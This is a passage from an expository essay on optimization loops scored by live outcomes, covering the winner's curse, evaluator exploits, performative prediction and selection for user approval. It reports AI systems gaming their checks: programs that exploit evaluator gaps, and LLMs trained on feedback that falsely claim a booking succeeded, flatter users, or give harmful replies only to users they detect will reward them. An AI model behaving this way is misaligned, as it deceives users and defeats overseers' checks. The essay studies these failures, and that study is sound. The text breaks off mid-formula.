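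No method can make both as small as possible. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the tighter the limit a method guarantees on its total loss, the larger its smallest achievable simple regret. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), a survey, gives the relationship as

simple regret ≥ exp(−*A* × total loss)

for some positive constant *A*. The reason is intuitive. To keep the total loss low, a search must stop using a candidate soon after it begins to look worse than the others. Some of those candidates were only unlucky, and the search never collects enough evidence to find out.

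A company that plans to keep the winning design for a long time can reasonably accept many lost sales during the search. If a website's average design sells to 5.0% of visitors and the best possible design to 8.5%, showing randomly chosen designs to 10,000 visitors produces about 500 sales instead of 850, a loss of 350. A winner that falls short of the best design by only 0.1 percentage points would lose the same number over its next 350,000 visitors. On a busy site, the quality of the final design therefore soon matters more than the sales lost during the search. A two-week promotion that ends when the search does has no later visitors, so only the total sales lost during the search matter.

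YouTube's outer formula covers only the final configuration and leaves out what happens to viewers during the search. In practice, the slow loop limits their exposure by ending weak experiments, which Wang and colleagues justify by the expense of live traffic. In the terms of *Selection vs Control*, the system has the objective of a selection process, but every step it takes has consequences.

Regret also measures only what the company scores, so keeping it low doesn't necessarily protect the people in a trial. If the company scores sales, a checkout page that pressures visitors into buying things they don't need lowers regret, although the visitors are worse off.

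### Evolving web pages on live traffic

Companies were running evolutionary search on live users years before language models could write useful programs. The best-documented example is Ascend, which Sentient Technologies began selling in September 2016. *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues, 2017) explains how Ascend works to raise a web page's conversion rate, the share of visitors who do what the site's owner wants, such as registering or buying.

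Ascend evolves page designs, which are much simpler than programs. A human designer lists the elements that may change, such as the headline, background and button colour, along with a few permitted values for each. A candidate is one combination of values, and crossover and random mutation produce new ones. There can still be millions of combinations, and designers find it hard to predict how the elements interact. For example, a green button might work only with a small header.

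Ascend shows each new page to about 2,000 visitors and scores it by their behaviour. It keeps the better half of the pages and builds the next generation from them. Miikkulainen and colleagues warn that "exploration incurs real cost to the customer", meaning the company that owns the site. To limit this cost, Ascend starts with pages that each differ from the site's current page in a single element, rather than with random pages. Most of the first generation therefore performs about as well as the current page.

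Their case study is a site that connects people with online education programmes. The designers supplied nine elements, giving 381,024 possible pages. Over 60 days in late 2016, Ascend went through four generations and tested 111 pages in 599,008 interactions with users. The best page had an estimated conversion rate of 8.22%, which was 46.6% higher than the original's 5.61%. A separate A/B test later found an improvement of 43.5%.

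The site seems to have gained sign-ups overall even during the experiment, because the average page in the trial converted better than the original. Some pages were presumably worse than the original, and every page but the best had some regret, but the example shows that a live search with a cautious starting point can gain more than it loses while it runs. Avoiding a net loss is probably harder in YouTube's search, because engineers had already heavily optimized the existing system and a random change is more likely to hurt it.

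The winning page also shows that selection on live behaviour can favour qualities that were not goals of the search. During the experiment, the human designers called Ascend "the ugly widget generator". The best pages had bright backgrounds and more active button text, such as "Get Started" in place of "Request Info". Miikkulainen, Brundage and colleagues write in *Ascend by Evolv*, a later account of the same system, that Ascend created a sense of urgency that the original page lacked. The designers had supplied all the pieces, but the pages that conveyed urgency survived because more visitors clicked.

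*Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) reports that Ascend had been used on hundreds of websites by then and routinely improved their conversion rates by 10–200%. *Ascend by Evolv* lists 11 examples from its first year, with gains from 9% for a payments company to 434% for a seller of classic cars. These gains are weaker evidence than the education case because the list includes no intervals and doesn't show how many of the gains came from a separate test.

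Ascend's first version gave every new page the same number of visitors, even pages that were clearly failing. In *Enhancing Evolutionary Conversion Rate Optimization via Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, Qiu and Miikkulainen (2018) tried to waste less traffic on such pages. One of their methods, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible conversion rates for each page. For each visitor, it draws one rate at random from each page's range and shows the page with the highest draw. Pages that keep failing are soon shown rarely, while a page with little data still gets an occasional chance.

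On simulated traffic, averaged over 500 runs, this method and a related one raised both the best page's conversion rate and the overall rate during the search by 5–10%. The two objectives trade off mathematically, but splitting visitors equally is wasteful enough that a search can improve on both. Qiu and Miikkulainen still developed two versions. One is meant for choosing a lasting winner and sets aside visitors for a final comparison of the leading pages. The other, for short campaigns, maximizes conversions throughout and replaces only a small share of its pages in each generation.

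Miikkulainen and colleagues also suggested an "always-on" version that would search continuously using a small part of a site's traffic. Visitors' behaviour changes with the seasons and over longer periods, so a winning page gradually becomes less effective. An always-on system would have no final winner, and the loss over all trials would be the only sensible objective.

### Lucky winners

Live scores are noisy because chance affects which users enter a trial and what they do. A search that picks the highest of many noisy scores therefore tends to pick a candidate whose score reflects luck as well as quality. This overestimate of the candidate's performance is known as the winner's curse.

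Its size is easy to work out in the simplest case. Suppose *K* candidates are all exactly as good as the current version, and each measured gain has a standard error of σ, which is the typical size of its random error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, then on average

highest measured gain = κ × σ

where κ depends only on *K*. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. For 100 candidates it is about 2.5.

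Several of the YouTube-level gains have 95% intervals of about ±0.03 points, or about two standard errors each way, so the standard error is about 0.015 points. On average, the best of 100 worthless candidates would appear to gain about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.04 points. The YouTube-level gains that Wang and colleagues report as significant are 0.05 or 0.06 points.

This calculation is only illustrative, because Wang and colleagues don't give the number of live trials behind each launch or say whether the reported figures come from the same trials that picked the winners. If each discovery was the best of four live candidates, luck would account for only about 0.015 points. The surface-level results are also harder to explain by luck. The reward tuning gained 0.21 points with a standard error of about 0.04, while the best of 100 worthless candidates would show a gain of only about 0.10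 points. So the system very probably found real improvements, but the YouTube-level gains could be substantially overstated.

The published figures for Ascend's education site, 2,000 visitors per page and a conversion rate of 5.61%, give a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points for each page's rate. If all 37 pages in the first generation had been exactly as good as the original, chance alone would still have given the top-scoring page a measured rate of about 6.7%, nearly 20% above the original's. Miikkulainen and colleagues saw this effect in their data. The best page's estimated rate jumped at the start of each generation, when new pages had few visitors, and then fell as more people arrived. The final winner was far enough ahead, and had enough visitors, that most of its lead remained in the separate test.

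Noise can make a search choose the wrong candidate and overestimate the one it chooses. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate these two errors in *Valuing Winners*. Suppose page A truly converts 5.0% of visitors and page B 4.8%, but a test measures 4.9% for A and 5.1% for B. The company picks B, overestimates it by 0.3 percentage points, and loses 0.2 points by not choosing A. In their simulations, no single statistical correction was best for both problems. Picking the highest measured score worked well for limiting the loss, but it overestimated the winner when the candidates were similar. A search loop needs accurate estimates too, because the proposer reads them in the archive and builds on whatever seems to have worked.

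Program search has this problem even with a closed evaluator, if the evaluator is small and noisy. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied searches for agent scaffolds, which are programs that make a series of calls to a language model to solve a problem. The searches scored candidates on questions from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the researchers then tested the winners on the 2025 questions. Such searches typically use only about 100 questions per candidate, counting repeats, to save money.

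The accuracy of the evolved winners fell by more than 10% between the two sets. Part of the fall was probably due to harder questions in 2025, since a simple hand-written scaffold, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, also lost about 5%. But when Gideoni and colleagues rescored the winners ten times on the original questions, their accuracy was lower than the search had recorded. They conclude that the searches had chosen scaffolds mostly by chance. The hand-written scaffold beat all of the evolved ones on the 2025 questions, and a purpose-built evolutionary system did no better than sampling programs at random and keeping the best.

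*Feedback Over Form* (2026), which evolved pipelines of small language models for writing code, found the same problem on a smaller scale. The pipelines' scores dropped by 5–7% when the researchers averaged five runs instead of relying on one. The pipeline with the best average came from a different search run than the pipeline that scored highest during the search.

Over many rounds, keeping versions that scored well by luck can make a system worse even as its recorded scores steadily rise. Hu and Tang studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps each new version that scores better than the old one. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4–39% of later rewrites were real improvements. When the loops scored candidates on the same 16 test items throughout, the final score exceeded the true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, the excess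 was 1 to 5 points.

Those loops reused their test items, while a live loop usually gets new visitors for each trial. Hu and Tang's mathematical model also covers trials with new visitors. Suppose every candidate lowers the true metric by 0.01 points, and the standard error is 0.015 points, as in the YouTube example. The loop tries four candidates per round and adopts the best one if its measured gain is positive. If the errors are independent, at least one of the four will look like an improvement in about 69% of rounds. After ten rounds, the loop will have recorded about seven improvements on average, and the true metric will have fallen by about 0.07 points.

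That example is deliberately pessimistic, since a real search also finds some good candidates. To protect against this kind of drift, the YouTube system's fast loop removes many poor candidates before they reach a live trial, and people review the metrics at the end. The reward tuning had only the human review.

Larger trials reduce the noise, but they also expose more people to each candidate. Halving the standard error takes four times as many users. Ascend would have needed 50,000 visitors per page instead of 2,000 to reduce the standard error on the education site from 0.5 to 0.1 percentage points. The first generation of 37 pages would then have used 1.85 million visits, about three times as many as the whole 60-day experiment. A search needs far fewer users if it accepts noisy scores along the way and retests only the leading candidates, as Miikkulainen and colleagues did with their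 top three.

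## How scores rise without the task being done better

Retesting a winning candidate exposes a score that came from luck, but it doesn't help when the candidate scores high every time without doing the intended task. Such evaluator exploits are common even with closed evaluators, where they are easiest to study because researchers can rerun both the program and the test.

### Exploits in closed tests

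Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, ran three program-search systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 candidates for each system and task. One task was to schedule 300 transactions to maximize the work completed per second. The best evolved program scored about five times as high as independent sampling, in which the language model writes each program without seeing earlier ones. But that program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator didn't check whether the rest were scheduled. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, evolution's score fell from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of independent sampling.

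Selection spreads an exploit the same way it spreads a good idea. The search tends to pick high scorers as parents and includes them in the proposer's prompt as examples of success. Many edits to an exploiting program leave the exploit in place, so its descendants also score highly, whatever else has changed. On the scheduling task, programs without the exploit couldn't catch up, because complete schedules scored at most about 4,400 while the exploit scored 21,277. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score.

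Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended in the exploit, so the language model seldom found it. But people often run a search many times and keep the best result. If 2.5% of runs end in an exploit, and the runs are independent, the best of 40 will be an exploit about 64% of the time.

Two other evaluators in the study had similar gaps. The evaluator for a task about serving language-model requests would accept a program that answered only 2% of them, and in 22 of 120 runs the top-scoring program failed a check on how much of the work it did. In a task about sending data between cloud centres at low cost, the simulator took its prices from the submitted plan instead of the real network, so a program could understate the cost of its plan. Rerunning such a program gives the same false cost every time. Oved and colleagues caught the false costs only by comparing the network in the plan with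 the one they had supplied. The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks checked the output fully, and neither task produced any exploits.

An exploit can begin as a very small change. While a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results in a memory called the KV cache, which can grow very large. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved rules for deciding which parts of this memory to discard. In two of four runs, the winning rule supposedly discarded 88% of the cache and still scored 95.6 on a reading benchmark, compared with 95.7 with the whole cache.

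The winning rules had discarded nothing. The proposer had deleted the few characters of code that shortened a sorted list to the permitted length, so the program returned the whole list, and the evaluator didn't check its length. After Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters and enforced the length, the two apparent breakthroughs scored 68.2 and 27.0, both worse than the 69.2 of an existing hand-designed method. The deletion looks like an ordinary programming mistake, and it became an exploit only because selection kept it.

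The same exploit reappeared in a longer run, in code that the researchers had marked as closed to editing. Their software, OpenEvolve, gave the language model no information about the markings and did not reject edits that ignored them. By round 1,073 the search had found its best genuine rule, which scored 90.7, but by round 1,264 it had replaced that rule with one that inflated the score to 95.6 by keeping the whole cache.

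*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months, and describes this behaviour, also called reward hacking, as "a frequent failure pattern". AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but a candidate program can change things the evaluator relies on. One user reported a program that defined a new kind of list and changed the meaning of its length. A critique agent's check for known loopholes before each run removed many of them, but new ones still emerged during the search. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The mathematicians learned to watch short exploratory runs, correct the evaluator and start again.

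A score can also mislead when every program does the task as intended. A search may fit its programs so closely to the public test cases that they do worse on others. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that a search with the ShinkaEvolve framework raised its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests. OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem, so the public score alone was not enough to tell which search had made real progress.

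### When the weak point is a person

In a closed loop, any flaw that a candidate exploits is in the test code, so an engineer can fix it once and rescore every program in the archive. The engineer can also usually check a plain fact, such as whether a schedule contains all 300 transactions.

When programs are scored by real-world outcomes, the flaw they exploit may be in people's judgment or an institution's rules. A message-writing program could raise sales because customers tend to believe confident claims, and a loan-application program could succeed by finding a gap in a bank's approval rules. Engineers can't change how the customers responded and rerun the month. The search also has to repeat the exploit on more people to confirm that it works.

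It may be unclear whether a candidate is an exploit. Some visitors who responded to Ascend's urgent-sounding pages may have signed up for a course they had long meant to take, while others may have rushed into one they didn't want. Both kinds of visitor add the same amount to the score. Data outside the score, such as how many visitors finished the course, could distinguish them, but it would be available only long after the search had chosen its page.

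Live loops can have weak points in software and equipment too. YouTube's system rewrites the reward that its own ranking model learns from, and evolved circuits have used stray signals that their designers didn't know about. People also differ from test code in that they respond to what a candidate does, so a live candidate can help produce the data used to score it.

### Candidates that change their own data

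A bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default and so helps make the prediction true. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and give a mathematical account of how to judge a model that makes them.

Write θ for the model's parameters and ℓ(*Z*; θ) for its error on a case *Z*. In ordinary machine learning, the cases come from a distribution that stays the same whatever the model predicts. Here they come from *D*(θ), the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of model θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it helps to create:

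PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over cases *Z* from *D*(θ)

The usual response to changing data is to retrain. Each new model minimizes its error on the data that the previous one produced. If this process settles down, it reaches a stable model, which is the best model for the data that it produces itself. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. The two definitions differ only in where the data comes from:

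stable: θ_S = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over *D*(θ_S)

optimal: θ_O = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(*Z*; θ) over *D*(θ)

For the stable model, the data stays fixed while the alternatives compete. For the optimal one, every alternative brings its own data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the forecast. In a simplified version, the chance of heads is 70% when the forecast is 50%, and it rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points the forecast rises above 50%. The forecaster's score is the average squared error, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0.

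| Forecaster | Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

A forecaster that starts at 50% and keeps retraining will move to 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%, and end up at 75%, where its forecast exactly matches the coin's chance of heads. The forecast with the lowest average error is wrong by almost seven points. It exaggerates the chance of heads, but it also raises that chance, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. This lowers the average error by more than the exaggeration adds.

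The effect depends on how strongly the forecast influences the coin. If μ is the coin's original lean towards heads (here 0.2) and ε is the strength of the influence (also 0.2), the stable forecast exceeds one half by μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one by μ/(1 − 2ε). If ε were only 0.05, the two forecasts would be 71.1% and 72.2%. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that when the error function is well behaved and the data changes only gradually with the model, every stable model lies close to every optimal one.

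Live selection favours the optimal forecast. If a search scores forecasts on old records, all of them are compared with the same past flips, so exaggerating a forecast gives it no advantage. If the search instead gives each forecast its own coin and measures the error, each forecast is scored on a coin that it has already influenced. With enough flips, the 83.3% forecast will beat the 75% one. Keeping the candidate with the lowest error is enough to produce this result, even if no part of the search represents the influence or aims at it. Ranking candidates by live scores amounts to ranking them by performative risk, provided that their effects appear during the trial.

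In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop algorithms that reduce performative risk directly. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that an optimal model never has a higher performative risk than a stable one. That guarantee benefits whoever owns the score, but it doesn't cover the people whose behaviour the model predicts. A bank that scored its model only on prediction error could improve the score by charging risky customers so much that almost all of them defaulted.

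Noise gives some protection against subtle steering. In the coin example, a trial would need almost 30,000 flips of each coin before the difference between the stable and optimal forecasts reached two standard errors. A strong influence would be detectable after far fewer flips.

The theory also leaves out carry-over, the effect of earlier deployments on later data, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model produces the same data whenever someone deploys it. Carry-over creates an incentive that a search may or may not act on.

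### Hidden incentives

A recommender can improve its accuracy by predicting its users better or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning system will use the second method. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. It can be good, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer and so changes the data it receives. But the shift is harmful if a news service makes its readers more extreme because extreme readers click more predictably.

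Krueger and colleagues say that a learner has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would raise its score. The incentive is revealed if the learner would come to behave that way with enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way, which a weak learner may fail to do. For example, a recommender has an incentive to drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict, but the incentive stays hidden if training never connects the recommender's choices with which users come back. Companies may be relying on such incentives staying hidden without realizing it, and a change to the training method could then reveal them even though the goal is unchanged.

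They built two simple tests to find out which algorithms reveal such incentives. In the prediction test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected loss at that step. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first has a variance of σ², unless the learner's previous prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly zero and the learner can predict it perfectly.

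An honest learner pays the two variances at each step, on average. A learner that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number pays nothing for the first, but adds the square of its own bias to the cost of the second:

honest cost = σ² + 1

shifting cost ≈ 0 + 1 + 0.5² = 1.25

Shifting therefore lowers the total error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25. If σ² is 1, the total falls from 2 to about 1.25. Raising the prediction adds 0.25 to the error immediately, but the benefit arrives only at the next step. Ordinary training reduces the current error without connecting it to the previous prediction, so the incentive is present but should stay hidden.

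The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting adds ½ to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −½. The designers tell the agent to care only about its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means the agent is giving up current reward to improve its future conditions.

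Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an evolutionary outer loop called population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. It also randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often failed both tests, although the penalties and rewards hadn't changed. Like program search, this loop selects and copies, but it evolves the parameters and settings of trained models rather than programs.

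This is partly because the outer loop compares learners after several steps, by which time those that gave up reward early to improve later conditions have begun to benefit. But learners failed even when the outer loop selected after every step, because the latest reward still reflects conditions that the agent's earlier behaviour created. In the dilemma test, an agent that has been defecting for some time earns −½, because its last move was a defection, while an established cooperator earns 0. Comparing their latest rewards therefore favours the cooperator, even though either agent would have earned more in that round by defecting.

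Control experiments support both explanations. A different outer loop, which maximized total reward over the interval, produced cooperation only when intervals were longer than one step. A simple learning algorithm with no outer loop failed in 10 of 30 runs, although Krueger and colleagues had to choose special starting conditions to produce these failures.

When programs are scored on live outcomes, a short scoring window may not be enough to hide the incentive to influence later scores. Suppose a company tests messaging programs on separate groups of customers, and each program's descendants inherit its group. A program's score this week partly depends on what its parent did to the same customers last week. Selection can therefore favour families of programs that make their customers easier to sell to, even if the company scores each program on only one week of sales.

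### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. With ten learners and ten copies, each learner moves to the next copy after every step. If a learner improves the conditions in one copy, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. Improving the conditions no longer helps a learner outcompete the others, so selection stops favouring that behaviour.

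In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was with small populations and very frequent selection. With ten learners and selection after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The remedy failed in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, which had ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article on a topic always made users more interested in that topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Each recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues trained them in populations of 20, with and without evolutionary selection for accuracy.

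Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests shift faster and further, and the mix of users narrow faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders under selection changed their audiences more than equally accurate recommenders without selection. Below 60%, they changed their audiences less, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could take advantage of the incentive.

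Context swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it was unsuited to the simulation because its copies diverge. A recommender that has adapted to one audience moves to another with different interests, where the best choice may differ. But in the prediction and dilemma tests, the same behaviour is best in every copy.

A company could try something similar by testing each new candidate on a fresh random sample of users. This should help when a candidate's effects are limited to the users it is tested on. It would help less if the effects spread through the market, for example because customers talk to one another or because one recommender learns from everyone's clicks.

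This 2020 work is best read as a proof that selection can reveal a hidden incentive, because each environment had the incentive built in. The simulated users were programmed to become more interested in whatever they saw, so the experiments can't show how often real people change in this way or how much a company would gain from it.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a platform temporarily raised the ranking scores of reminder videos for some users late at night. The boost ended with the campaign, but users' responses to the extra videos can enter the recommender's training data and so affect what it shows later. This carry-over should be larger for users whose estimated preferences were still uncertain. Nobody selected the boost for its later effects, so the experiment is evidence about carry-over but not about a search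 that exploits it.

### Selecting for approval

Most of the newer evidence about exploiting people concerns language models that learn from approval. The process is simpler than the one Krueger and colleagues studied, because the model usually influences a person and is rewarded for it within the same conversation. One well-documented case involved real users, and two other studies relied mainly on simulated users. In all three, training changed a language model's parameters, so none is an example of evolutionary program search.

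The case with real users is a failed update to GPT-4o, which was then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started withdrawing it four days later. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

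OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate their replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI then tested the finished model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The offline test results also looked good, though none of the offline tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

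The user test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured ratings, preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to please its users was likely to do well on all three. A guardrail metric has the same weakness if it depends on the approval that the search optimizes. The expert testers were useful because they judged the replies by a different standard.

This is strong evidence that user approval can mislead a large company, but weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a measurement of how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. People also made the decision to release, and they overruled a warning to do so. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

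Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied the same pressure in a controlled experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users in four settings: therapy, travel booking, advice about risky actions and political questions.

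Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the tool failed, but users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In the therapy setting, the model encouraged drug use and violence in users who rated encouragement highly.

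Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful replies, while still giving the others appropriate advice. An average across all users would barely show this, because the share of harmful replies would rise by only two percentage points even if every one of those users received one. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

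The remedies they tried only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

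Because the ratings were simulated, these results are limited evidence about real people. Williams and colleagues also chose settings in which they expected problems, and they concede that the one about risky actions is unrealistic. They tried training over conversations of up to ten steps to see whether longer horizons would produce more manipulation, as Krueger and colleagues' work suggests. It didn't, probably because the training became unstable. The results therefore support the idea that selection for approval can reward manipulation, but not the stronger idea that it rewards long-term changes to people.

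Competition for an audience may have a similar effect on honesty. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers chose the message they preferred from each pair. One method trained the model to imitate the winning messages. Another, called text feedback, also trained it to predict the readers' comments. A separate language model checked the messages for false or harmful content.

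The results for text feedback are as follows. The win rate is against the same model before training, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task and model | Win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
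| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

False content increased in five of the six rows, although the prompts told the models to be truthful. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation nearly tripled. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, but the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

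The effect is less dramatic than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained by imitation and the rise from Llama trained with text feedback. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, which amounts to about three more misleading pitches on a test set of 1,024 products. For elections, the summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. Llama's social media posts became both more persuasive and more accurate.

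El and Zou tested one result on people. Participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which is very unlikely to be due to chance. This confirms that training on simulated readers can make a model more persuasive to real ones, though it doesn't show that the false claims persuaded them.

The same pressure would probably exist in a program search that scored candidates by approval. Williams and colleagues blame imperfect feedback rather than their training method, and in preliminary experiments they got similar results from a method closer to evolutionary selection. Imitating the winners, as El and Zou did, is also a form of selection. But a live program search can usually test only a few hundred candidates, with a noisy score for each, so it may miss small advantages that training on thousands of conversations can find.

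Whether a candidate can single out the most persuadable 2% also depends on what it is allowed to do. A program that reads customer records and chooses a message for each person can do this, but a web page that looks the same to every visitor can't. An engineer might notice the targeting rule in the program's code. If the program instead passes the records to a language model and asks it to write the message, the code may contain no such rule.

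## Loops that keep adjusting a running system

Some companies now run search loops that have no end. Each winner becomes the live system's setting until the next round replaces it, so promotion happens inside the loop. Each round also produces real business results, which makes the loop mainly a control process.

CORAL at Meta and Sortify at the shopping platform Shopee, both from 2026, keep adjusting a running system. Unlike the YouTube system of Wang and colleagues, they choose settings and do not evolve code.

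### CORAL's three-day cycle

CORAL, which Meta described in September 2026, adjusts how a recommender divides a limited budget. Every three days, software summarizes how each part of the recommender is performing and estimates the effect of the previous change. A language model then reads this summary, along with the settings and results of the last three cycles, and proposes a limited adjustment to each part.

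A separate optimizer then checks the cost and, if the proposal is over budget, replaces it with the closest setting that fits. For example, if the model proposes 70 and 40 units for two parts that share a budget of 100, the optimizer changes the split to 65 and 35. This prevents the model from overspending, but not from putting the money in the wrong place. The new setting goes live without anyone approving it.

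Meta treats this as an optimization problem whose conditions keep changing. Write *s*ₜ for the setting in cycle *t*, *r*ₜ for the engagement it produces, *c*ₜ for its cost and *B* for the budget. For a problem of this kind, the regret over *T* cycles is

regret = sum over *t* = 1, …, *T* of [*r*ₜ(*s*ₜ\*) − *r*ₜ(*s*ₜ)]

where *s*ₜ\* = the *s* that maximizes *r*ₜ(*s*), subject to *c*ₜ(*s*) ≤ *B*

In the slot-machine problem, the best option stays the same, but here it has a subscript *t* because new videos and new habits can make a different setting best in every cycle. A loop that found the best setting in March and then stopped adjusting could have a large regret by June.

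Meta tested CORAL on two social platforms, in A/B experiments with millions of users. On the first, CORAL divided a budget among retrieval sources, the components that each supply some of the videos for the recommender to rank. On the second, CORAL decided how much computing to allocate to each group of users.

| Deployment | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Video retrieval | Round 1 | Small gain in watch time, no significant change in viewing sessions |
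| Video retrieval | Round 2 | No significant change |
| Video retrieval | Round 3 (several cycles) | Sessions +0.16%, watch time +0.15%, no added serving cost |
| Video retrieval | Separate settings for each user group | Sessions +0.23% among new users with little history |
| Computing capacity | Round 1 | Savings worth millions of dollars a year |
| Computing capacity | Round 2 | Savings 44% larger, engagement statistically unchanged |

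These experiments are good evidence that the final settings worked, but weaker evidence that the loop improves with experience, because the video deployment had only three rounds and the model overcorrected in the second. Meta chose the three-day cycle and three-cycle memory as sensible defaults, without tuning them.

A person currently watches CORAL's decisions and their effects. As confidence in the system grows, Meta plans to replace this supervision with automated guardrails: feasibility checks, limits on the size of each change, and safety constraints. The feasibility and size checks apply to one change at a time, so they wouldn't catch harm that builds up over many small, allowed changes.

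### Sortify's four-hour cycle

*Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Sortify, a much faster system that tunes seven numbers in the formula for ranking products on Shopee's product pages. The formula adds up factors such as expected orders, sales value and advertising revenue, and the seven numbers determine how much each counts.

Each round takes about four hours. Sortify collects 3.5 hours of A/B data on the current setting, scores 5,000 candidate settings offline, and puts the best one live. The offline score is based on "influence share", the percentage of the ranking that each factor accounts for. If two products differ by 3 points on sales value and 1 point on expected orders, sales value has a 75% influence share for that pair. The search looks for settings that raise the share of sales value while keeping other measurements within their limits.

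This score is a poor guide to actual sales, so Sortify keeps correcting it through what its designers call the belief channel. For each business metric, the channel predicts the live result from the offline one:

predicted live change = α × offline change + β

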